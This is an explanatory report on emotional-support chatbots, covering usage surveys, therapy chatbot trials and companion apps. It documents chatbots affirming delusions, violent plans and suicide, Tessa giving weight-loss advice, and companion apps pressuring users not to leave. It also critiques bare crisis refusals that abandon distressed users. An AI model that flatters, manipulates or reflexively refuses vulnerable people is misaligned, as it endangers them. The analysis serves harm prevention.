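# Emotional-support chatbots: the harms of too much affirmation and of too little support

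## What emotional-support chatbots are and the two ways they fail

An emotional-support chatbot is any chatbot that a person uses for comfort, advice or help in distress, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some are products for mental health or companionship, but most people who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. These assistants and many of the newer mental health chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to produce replies. Other mental health chatbots still follow fixed rules.

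Critics make two opposite complaints about emotional-support chatbots. Chatbots have affirmed things they should have questioned, and families have sued, alleging that this contributed to a relative's death. Chatbots have also refused to talk with people in distress and given them only a hotline number. Developers who correct strongly for one complaint tend to get more of the other.

### Three kinds of system

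Therapy chatbots are designed to deliver psychological treatment or exercises. Early ones such as Woebot and Wysa ran mainly on decision trees and fixed rules (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 2026). Therabot, a newer one from Dartmouth College, generates its replies. People use therapy chatbots because they want help with their mental health or because researchers have enrolled them in a trial.

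Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, have chatbots that play a friend, partner or character. People use them for company or for play, and some end up confiding in the character they talk to regularly.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not built for this purpose, but they seem to account for most of the use. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who had turned to a chatbot for mental health support. Of these, 87% had used ChatGPT, seven people had used Replika and two Character.AI. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, newspaper articles and lectures, and their average age was 45, so the survey is a poor guide to teenagers' use of companion apps. In a second sample of 73 psychology students, 96% had used ChatGPT and one person had used Character.AI.

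Few people seem to set out to use a general assistant as a confidant. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used LLMs for emotional support at least once a week, and had eight of them keep a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, school or planning tasks and gradually moved on to quarrels, worries and self-diagnosis. One participant could not remember how it began, and noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" People who start this way end up getting emotional support from a product that they did not choose for mental health and that its company has never tested for that use.

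### ELIZA

People confided in chatbots long before LLMs existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first well-known one between 1964 and 1966. He explained in full how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), partly to make it seem less magical.

The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It tried that keyword's templates until one matched, used the template to split the sentence into pieces, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template that matched "you" followed later by "me" isolated the word "hate". The program then dropped the opening words and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb in that position the same way. If it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

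Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's words back, because a therapist is one of the few conversational partners who can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. The speaker makes this assumption unaided, and Weizenbaum wrote that it serves the speaker "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood".

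Visitors to Weizenbaum's office told the program about their problems and relationships. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, they still felt a sense of intimacy with it after its workings were explained to them. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him develop the program over months, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private.

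People confided in ELIZA even though it added almost nothing to the conversation. It had no way to judge a belief, so it could hardly endorse one. An LLM writes its own sentences, which makes it far more useful to someone in trouble but also lets it tell that person that a false belief is true.

### How many people use them, and why

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A week later KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% had used them for mental health information or advice in the past year. KFF's figure includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Only 9% of adults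 had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's 10%.

Wider definitions give larger numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted social, emotional and personal uses together and found them among 27% of American adults who use the internet. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that a third of citizens had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, 4% of them daily. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reported that result, but its headline substantially overstates the finding, since the question was not specifically about therapy.

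Seeking support from AI is common among people who already use it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) reports that 31% of regular users do so. In November, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on a study of adults who use generative AI, in which nearly a third overall sought support from it, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress. People who bring their troubles to a chatbot are therefore probably worse off, on average, than its users in general.

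Users also tend to be younger. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had sought mental health advice from AI, against 8% of those aged 50 and over. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had sought such advice, or about 8.2 million young Americans. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

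Users report being satisfied. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned 270 people in 29 countries who had used ChatGPT for purposes ranging from companionship to managing panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and only one rated it not helpful at all. But they had excluded anyone who had tried it only once or twice, which removes most of the people who gave up. A more serious problem with such ratings is that agreement is pleasant, so a user may well score a reply as helpful because it endorsed something it should have challenged.

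The reasons people give are mostly about convenience, privacy and money. KFF asked people who had used AI for physical or mental health what their major reasons were. The most common was wanting quick information or support (65%), while 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private, 19% could not afford a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have sought mental health advice from AI (30% against 14%).

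Some people use these chatbots even though they have friends or a therapist. Participants told Vecchione and colleagues that they did not want to wear out friends with their complaints, or that they felt judged by any human listener, however kind. More than half of the Belgian students were or had been in treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

Human care is scarce. In December 2025, 137 million Americans, 40% of the population, lived in areas the government designates as short of mental health professionals, according to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025). It cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services. Providers in the shortage areas meet about 27% of the need, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. Some people also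 go untreated because of cost or because they don't feel they need treatment. Of 29.5 million American adults who had a mental illness in 2024 and received no treatment, only 6.1 million felt they needed it, and 65% of those named cost as a main obstacle. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025), and in low-income countries fewer than 10% of affected people receive care.

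When a user is in serious distress, a chatbot's advice to see a therapist is generally sound, but many of these users turned to the chatbot because they faced a waiting list for therapy or couldn't afford it.

### Validation, over-affirmation and refusal

Validation means acknowledging that a person's feelings are understandable, without endorsing their beliefs or plans. Over-affirmation means endorsing a person's beliefs, plans or self-image beyond what the facts or the person's safety warrant. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear, and over-affirmation is the form it takes in emotional support. One suspected cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people, or a second model that predicts people's ratings, score highly.

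Much of the literature conflates validation with over-affirmation. Bernaerts and colleagues, for example, describe chatbot sycophancy as affirming users' "feelings and behaviors". But a good listener can accept all of a person's feelings and still object to what the person plans to do about them. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues worried about one-sided validation, in which a chatbot hears one party to a quarrel and takes that party's side. This report counts that as over-affirmation.

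A refusal is a reply that openly or in effect declines to engage with what the user shared. A crisis referral directs the user to a hotline, clinician, emergency service or trusted person. It can be part of a warm and attentive reply, and it amounts to a refusal only when the reply offers nothing else.

Suppose someone who has been writing to a chatbot about losing their job adds, "my family would be better off without me." The message and these four replies are invented.

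| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Validating | "That sounds like a terrible weight to carry. After the month you've had, I can see why you feel so low." |
| Over-affirming | "You know your family better than anyone. If you've concluded that you're a burden to them, I trust your judgement." |
| Refusing | "I can't help with this. Please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional." |
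| Validating while questioning | "That sounds like a terrible weight to carry. I don't think losing a job means your family would be better off without you, and I doubt they'd say so. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" |

The over-affirming reply wrongly accepts the user's premise. It never mentions death, so a filter that looks for alarming words would let it through. The refusing reply gives correct advice but shows no sign that anyone has taken in what the user wrote. The purely validating reply is kind and says nothing false, but it leaves the user's belief unchanged, and whether that is good enough depends on the user.

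That is unclear from the message. Clinicians grade suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) from passive (a wish to be dead) through active thoughts to intent. Someone might type those words out of exhaustion alone, with a passive wish to be dead, or as a kind of farewell.

### Guessing who is at risk

A clinician can watch a person's face, ask again or call a relative, but a chatbot usually has only the text. The company that runs it must decide in advance how much evidence of danger will change the chatbot's reply. If the threshold is low, the chatbot breaks off conversations with many people who are in no danger, and if it is high, the chatbot keeps soothing and agreeing with a few people who are in danger.

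Because dangerous cases are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which would be 15 people in a group of 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of those 15 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,985 would catch about 14 people (0.95 × 15 = 14.25) and miss about one. It would also interrupt about 100 people who show no such signs (0.01 × 9,985 = 99.85), so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

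The company can require more evidence before the detector flags someone. If the detector then wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary users but catches 70% of those at risk, false alarms fall from 100 to 10, while the number of at-risk people it misses rises from about one to four or five. No threshold eliminates both errors. With a million users, the original detector would miss 75 at-risk people and wrongly interrupt nearly 10,000 others.

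Real errors would probably be less evenly spread than this. People who write about grief, illness or past suicidal thoughts use much the same words as people in danger, so false alarms would fall mostly on users who are already having a hard time. If these users resemble the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, many have told nobody that they talk to a chatbot about their problems.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the chatbot responds. If a flag triggers a canned refusal, the 100 people flagged by mistake lose the conversation they came for. If it triggers a reply like the fourth one in the table, they get a direct question at an awkward moment, but can answer no and carry on. Their answer also gives the chatbot evidence that the detector didn't have.

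That is why the trade-off is not strict. A reply can engage warmly with someone and still disagree with them. Human therapists have a duty to work this way. Vecchione and colleagues list the ability to challenge patterns that sustain distress among the things that separate therapy from mere rapport. A chatbot that routinely questioned hopeless conclusions would depend less on the detector, because it would at least not agree with the hopeless conclusions of the one person in 10,000 whom the detector misses.

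Such a chatbot is hard to build. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training LLMs to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, and more so when users disclosed vulnerability. In present models, warmth and agreement tend to rise together unless developers work to separate them. A model may also give the fourth reply early in a conversation and something close to the second after an hour of pleading. Only a multi-turn test, which scores a whole conversation rather than a single reply, would reveal this. Some situations do force a choice, such as when a user asks for a fact that is harmless to nearly everyone but dangerous to a few, or answers yes to the direct question and then turns down every suggestion of human help.

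## Therapy chatbots from Woebot to Therabot

Much of the clinical trial evidence on emotional-support chatbots comes from therapy chatbots, even though far more people confide in ChatGPT. Scripted therapy chatbots send only messages that clinicians wrote in advance. Those that run on an LLM can tailor their replies to what a user writes, but their makers can't review every possible reply beforehand.

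### Woebot and Wysa: how a script works

A scripted therapy chatbot follows a decision tree of prewritten messages. The user's answer, often a tap on a suggested reply, determines which message comes next. Most of the messages lead the user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice distorted thoughts, test them and change their behaviour.

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, described Woebot's conversations. Each one opened by asking what was going on in the user's world and then about their mood, which the user gave as a word or an emoji. Users who chose loneliness were told "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely", and those who were anxious were offered help with whatever was making them anxious. A short video or word game about distorted thinking followed.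 At certain points software interpreted typed answers, but only to decide which branch to follow. On the first day, Woebot's messages compared it to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" and warned that the psychologist monitoring the service did not do so in real time.

In one of Woebot's later exercises, the user wrote down a negative thought, named the distortion in it and worked out a more balanced alternative. This is a clever way to avoid over-affirmation, because the user questions the thought and the chatbot doesn't have to judge whether it is true or argue with the user.

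Wysa also combines mood tracking with CBT exercises. According to *The Digital Mirror*, it is better than Woebot at offering specific physical and mental exercises for getting through a difficult situation.

Scripted chatbots also check what users type for signs of danger, most simply by looking for keywords. In the 2017 trial, Woebot automatically gave helpline numbers to anyone who mentioned suicidality, self-harm or long-standing depression. Tess, another scripted chatbot, gave users in crisis hotline numbers and encouraged them to end the chat and seek professional help, according to *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression*. That comes close to a refusal, though a chatbot with only prewritten messages has little else to offer in a crisis.

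A script controls what a chatbot can say but doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will say it at the right time. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot that they had been raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, then added that "it also shows me how much you care about connexion". That praise might suit a user upset about a friendship, but the software had failed to recognise what this user was describing.

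### Woebot's 2017 trial

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through social media pages for a US university community. All said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and referred the other 36 to a government e-book about depression in college students.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. At the end of the trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the e-book group averaged 13.7, an effect size of 0.44 (a little under half a standard deviation). Both averages still indicated moderate depression. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety.

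The result was respectable for a first trial, but the trial wasn't a strong test. Participants knew which group they were in, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Woebot also messaged its users every day or two, which an e-book can't do, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention rather than the CBT. Alison Darcy, one of the three authors, founded the company that made Woebot.

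A later trial found four weeks of Woebot no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. The review includes no effect size or significance test for that comparison, so the finding adds only a little evidence.

### Tessa

Tessa was a scripted chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit. Two small studies found that it reduced concerns about weight, according to the television station KSHB. The team chose not to use AI-generated replies because, as Fitzsimmons-Craft explained in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), AI "isn't ready for this population".

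In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested resources on healthy eating and, when Maxwell asked for more detail, gave advice on losing weight. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

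Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. A filter for dangerous content would probably have passed it, since magazines print similar tips every week. The advice was dangerous because Tessa's users were by definition people at risk of an eating disorder.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said those lines came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the team had written them. NEDA and Cass both apologised.

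The timing made things worse because NEDA was closing its human helpline. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa would completely replace the helpline's staff on 1 June. Thompson later said that people had conflated two separate decisions, but Thompson's March email to helpline volunteers had described a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa.

The two small studies had tested a scripted chatbot, but by 2023 the public was using a different one under the same name. After any therapy chatbot is upgraded, earlier studies of it may no longer apply, and LLMs are upgraded often.

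### Adding an LLM to Woebot

Woebot's makers also wanted generated replies, but they tried to constrain them and ran a trial before any release. In October 2023 they randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted version of their newer product or an LLM version for two weeks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the layered safeguards.

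Software first checked each typed message for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent attempt. If it found either, it withheld the message from the LLM and offered the user a list of helplines. A second check caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and steered the user back to the exercise. The LLM received the remaining messages along with rules that clinicians helped write, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice. A commercial content filter then screened the exchange, and a last check looked for banned words and formatting errors before the user saw anything.

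The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. Users confirmed 98% of the time that the generative version had understood their problem, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

These are good results on a narrow test. Every author worked for Woebot Health, and the company excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. The study did not measure whether symptoms improved. The safeguards also had no rule covering over-affirmation. When a user wrote only that they were hungover, the chatbot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The researchers considered the reply undesirable but counted it as a pass because it contained no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language.

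Woebot Health never released this version. It closed the existing app on 30 June 2025, eight years after launching it on Facebook Messenger. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported the planned closure in April. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had also issued no guidance on how developers should test products based on LLMs. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something that would not need the FDA's approval. Woebot's former users could still turn to ChatGPT, which had never gone through the FDA's process.

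### Therabot

The Dartmouth team began developing Therabot in 2019. Its first chatbot gave despairing replies and made suicidal statements of its own, and the next one always blamed users' problems on their parents, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

The team built the version that reached a trial by fine-tuning an LLM, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Research assistants wrote the examples, which were model conversations based on CBT and other techniques, according to the trial's registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised throughout. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, said that more than 90% of an earlier version's replies had followed best practice. That persuaded the team to go ahead, although up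 to one reply in ten had not followed it.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, NEJM AI) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The team gave 106 of them Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using the chatbot for another four.

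Participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The registry entry shows that the team selected them by questionnaire, although Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, described them as diagnosed. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the eating-disorder group was at elevated risk but had no established disorder. The team excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and those receiving treatment for active suicidality.

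Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These are changes from the users' own starting points, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. In the more informative comparison with the waiting list, Heinz and colleagues found that Therabot's users improved significantly more in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

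Therabot users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Nearly three-quarters were receiving no other treatment.

Jacobson called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial can't establish that, because no participants were assigned to a therapist. The waiting list it used instead is also easy to outperform, because the people on it know they are getting nothing. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to use an active control, a comparison group that also receives some kind of help.

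#### What happened in a crisis

Hepburn says in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that Therabot's team spent two of its five years of development on safety. Software monitored each conversation for signs of crisis. When it found any, a flashing button appeared that could connect the user directly to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted the user. Meanwhile, Therabot kept talking, even if the user ignored the button and would not answer the phone. It acknowledged the danger in its own words instead of switching to a standard warning.

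Jacobson defended this choice by arguing that people in danger should not lose a source of help they are willing to use. It also makes false alarms less disruptive. Jacobson said the software sometimes flagged people who were talking about death with no intention of acting, and those users could ignore the button and continue the conversation.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal ideation and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. A human monitored every interaction, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, so the trial tested Therabot and its supervisors together. Users sent roughly 27,000 messages, or about one intervention per thousand messages. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions over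 a similar period. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to work "fully autonomously in mental health".

### Human back-up on a larger scale

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives some idea of what that kind of supervision takes. In the study, clinicians supervised Sona, a generative mental health chatbot. In the second phase, the researchers followed 650 adults for 30 days, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Of these, 172 (26.5%) triggered at least one alert, usually through a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts and sometimes through what they told the chatbot.

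Clinicians first tried to contact people after about 12 minutes on average, but they reached only 73 of the 172. More than half of those they never reached went back to talking with the chatbot. Detecting risk seems to have been easier than reaching people. The software caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal ideation in a separate set of expert-labelled test conversations, and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 309 others.

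The clinicians completed 71 risk assessments, and only one found current suicidal thoughts. That person had triggered an alert at the start of the study but had not responded to calls, emails or texts. A month later they triggered another and answered by text. The clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police made contact in person. Sona's users came from paid research panels, and people who sought out the chatbot themselves might be more or less likely to answer the phone.

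### The test of 29 chatbots

Most chatbots have no clinicians on call. In 2025 Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University tested how 29 chatbots responded to a user who seemed increasingly suicidal. Of these, 24 were mental health chatbots and five were general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). The researchers based their messages on a standard clinical scale for suicide risk, starting with "I feel very depressed."

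Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that researchers checked whether each of 29 chatbots responded consistently, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its own limits clear. They rated a chatbot marginal if its response fell short but did not seem likely to increase the risk, and inadequate if its response was worse than that. None was adequate, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate.

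The failures varied in seriousness. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, usually the United States. That could be disastrous for a user in Poland, but a developer can fix it by adding a list of numbers and a question about location. Another failure is harder to fix. When one chatbot received the message "I think I will do it", it replied, "It's great to see that you're determined!" and asked for details of the plan. Like the chatbot that praised a child's concern for connection, it encouraged the user without recognising what they meant.

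The headline result also depends on a debatable standard. Pichowicz said a chatbot should tell a suicidal user directly, "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately". By the definitions used here, that is a refusal with a crisis referral, nearly the opposite of what Therabot's designers chose. A chatbot that listened well could fail this test by mishandling a phone number, while a canned message could satisfy much of it. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention, who was not involved, thought the test messages might not reflect what real users write, but that the call for safeguards was still relevant.

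Joe Braidwood, a founder of Yara AI, closed the therapy chatbot in late 2025, having decided that such chatbots can't be made safe enough for people in crisis. He wrote that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (*AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, Behavioral Health Business, 2025).

### Who benefits, and who was left out of the trials

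The evidence that therapy chatbots relieve depression is reasonably good. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 randomised trials with 1,737 participants and finds an average effect on depression of 0.36 standard deviations, somewhat below Woebot's first result. It cites a figure of 0.79 for CBT in general, although those trials had different patients and comparison groups. Effects on anxiety and stress were no longer significant after adjustment for publication bias, the tendency of trials with disappointing results to go unpublished.

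Eight of the 15 trials met fewer than three of six quality criteria, but the better trials reported larger effects, so poor methods may not be inflating the average. More importantly, only three trials enrolled clinical patients, and their combined result was compatible with no effect. None of the 15 trials lasted longer than 16 weeks. Only two involved a generative chatbot, so the pooled estimate mostly describes systems that choose from prewritten replies, as Woebot did.

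Trials also tend to exclude, for good ethical reasons, the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. An agreeable chatbot could seriously harm someone who is manic, psychotic or planning suicide, and neither the Therabot trial nor the trial of the generative Woebot provides much evidence about such users. Some of Therabot's participants did express suicidal thoughts, and staff were ready to call them when that happened.

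None of this transfers easily to general assistants, which lack Therabot's training examples and on-call staff. In one of the few direct comparisons, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. They concluded that the trends they saw might need a larger sample and longer use to become clinically meaningful. It is therefore still unclear whether a purpose-built chatbot helps a depressed user more than the general assistant most people already have.

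## Companion apps: Replika, Chai and Character.AI

The makers of therapy chatbots hope that users will get better and eventually stop needing the chatbot, but companion apps have no such end point. A user who becomes less lonely may well cancel the subscription, so the company's interests can conflict with the user's even when the chatbot is kind and the user enjoys talking to it.

### How a companion app is built

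Most companion apps give an LLM a persona, a written description of a character, so that its replies stay in role. Replika, which the American company Luka released in 2017, gives each user a single companion. On Chai and Character.AI, both founded in 2021, users write characters, each with a personality and an opening message, and publish them for others to talk to. Many are based on celebrities or figures from films and games.

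A model has no access to earlier conversations unless the software supplies them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of memory for a companion built on GPT-4. After every ten messages from the user, the software prompted the model to summarise information about the user in no more than 200 words. It included the summary in later conversations, so the companion could return to a worry about work that the user had mentioned days before. If the user stopped typing for two minutes, the software prompted the companion to check in.

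Companion chatbots also express affection and need. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika in which users felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after them. Someone who feels responsible for a chatbot has a reason to come back even if talking to it no longer helps.

Replika offers a "friend" for free and charges for a "partner" or "spouse". Chai shows advertisements to users who don't pay, so it earns more the longer they use the app. A subscription brings in the same amount however long the user talks, and long conversations raise computing costs, so the company's incentive is to keep users attached enough not to cancel.

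User reactions also shape the replies, through preference training with a commercial goal. Character.AI has let users rate each reply from one to four stars. Chai has trained its models on user feedback and paid cash prizes to outside developers whose models scored well on engagement.

### What companions do for loneliness

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, has published evidence for both sides of the debate about these apps. In one experiment in the 2024 paper, participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The other person was a stranger recruited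 on the same paid website, so the chatbot matched only a limited form of human company.

In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats. Their loneliness fell by an average of about six points per session, or 0.2 standard deviations. Over the week, loneliness declined at least as fast in a control group that only answered questionnaires. The chats seem to have relieved loneliness briefly, with little sign that the relief accumulated from one day to the next.

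In the experiment most useful to chatbot designers, De Freitas and colleagues instructed the same model to act either as a caring companion or as a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1. Most of the difference came from how heard users felt, and validation alone can create that feeling.

Human company may still work better over time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people's loneliness fell further when they texted a peer, chosen at random, every day than when they texted an AI companion. The peer group had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

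A week is also short compared with how long people use these apps. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the characters intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

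The associations were small, and almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues also measured final engagement, time with other people and final well-being at the same time, so companions may have displaced friends, or people whose friendships were fading may have turned to companions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment on general AI use, gives some support to the first explanation. Loneliness fell when people stopped using AI, and it fell further among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Giving up a companion app might not have the same effect, since its users would also lose a character they were attached to.

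### When the user says goodbye

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

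On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure. The rate was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai, and close to 60% for PolyBuzz and Talkie. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the companion would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and run by a public benefit corporation, never did any of this. The behaviour is therefore avoidable, although the audit can't show whether the other companies planned it or their models picked it up from romantic fiction and user ratings.

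The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Participants stayed for another 16 seconds on average when the companion only wished them well, 42 seconds when it said it existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, and enjoyment explained none of it. Guilt had no measurable role either, but De Freitas and colleagues had not expected much after a single short conversation. Users who have talked to the same companion for months might react differently.

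An extra minute of chat doesn't harm most people, and a human friend might also say "You're leaving already?" The problem is more serious when the user is isolated or suicidal and the character presents itself as someone who can't live without them.

### Characters that go along with a plan

Companion chatbots can affirm what a user plans to do, even when the plan is violent. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told a Replika companion at length about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he asked how he could reach his targets inside the castle, it replied that this was "not impossible". Prosecutors later suggested that the chatbot had strengthened his resolve.

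In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father of two in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a Chai chatbot. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. The chatbot was called Eliza, like Weizenbaum's program, but it ran on an LLM.

His widow shared the conversations with the press. According to published accounts, he came to believe that he could sacrifice himself in exchange for AI saving the planet, and the chatbot encouraged the idea. It asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and told him that they would live together in paradise.

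The widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. Nobody can establish that from the logs, because he was already in severe distress and outsiders know little about the rest of his life. The logs are much better evidence of how the chatbot behaved. It endorsed both a false belief and a plan to die, which makes this one of the clearest cases of over-affirmation on record.

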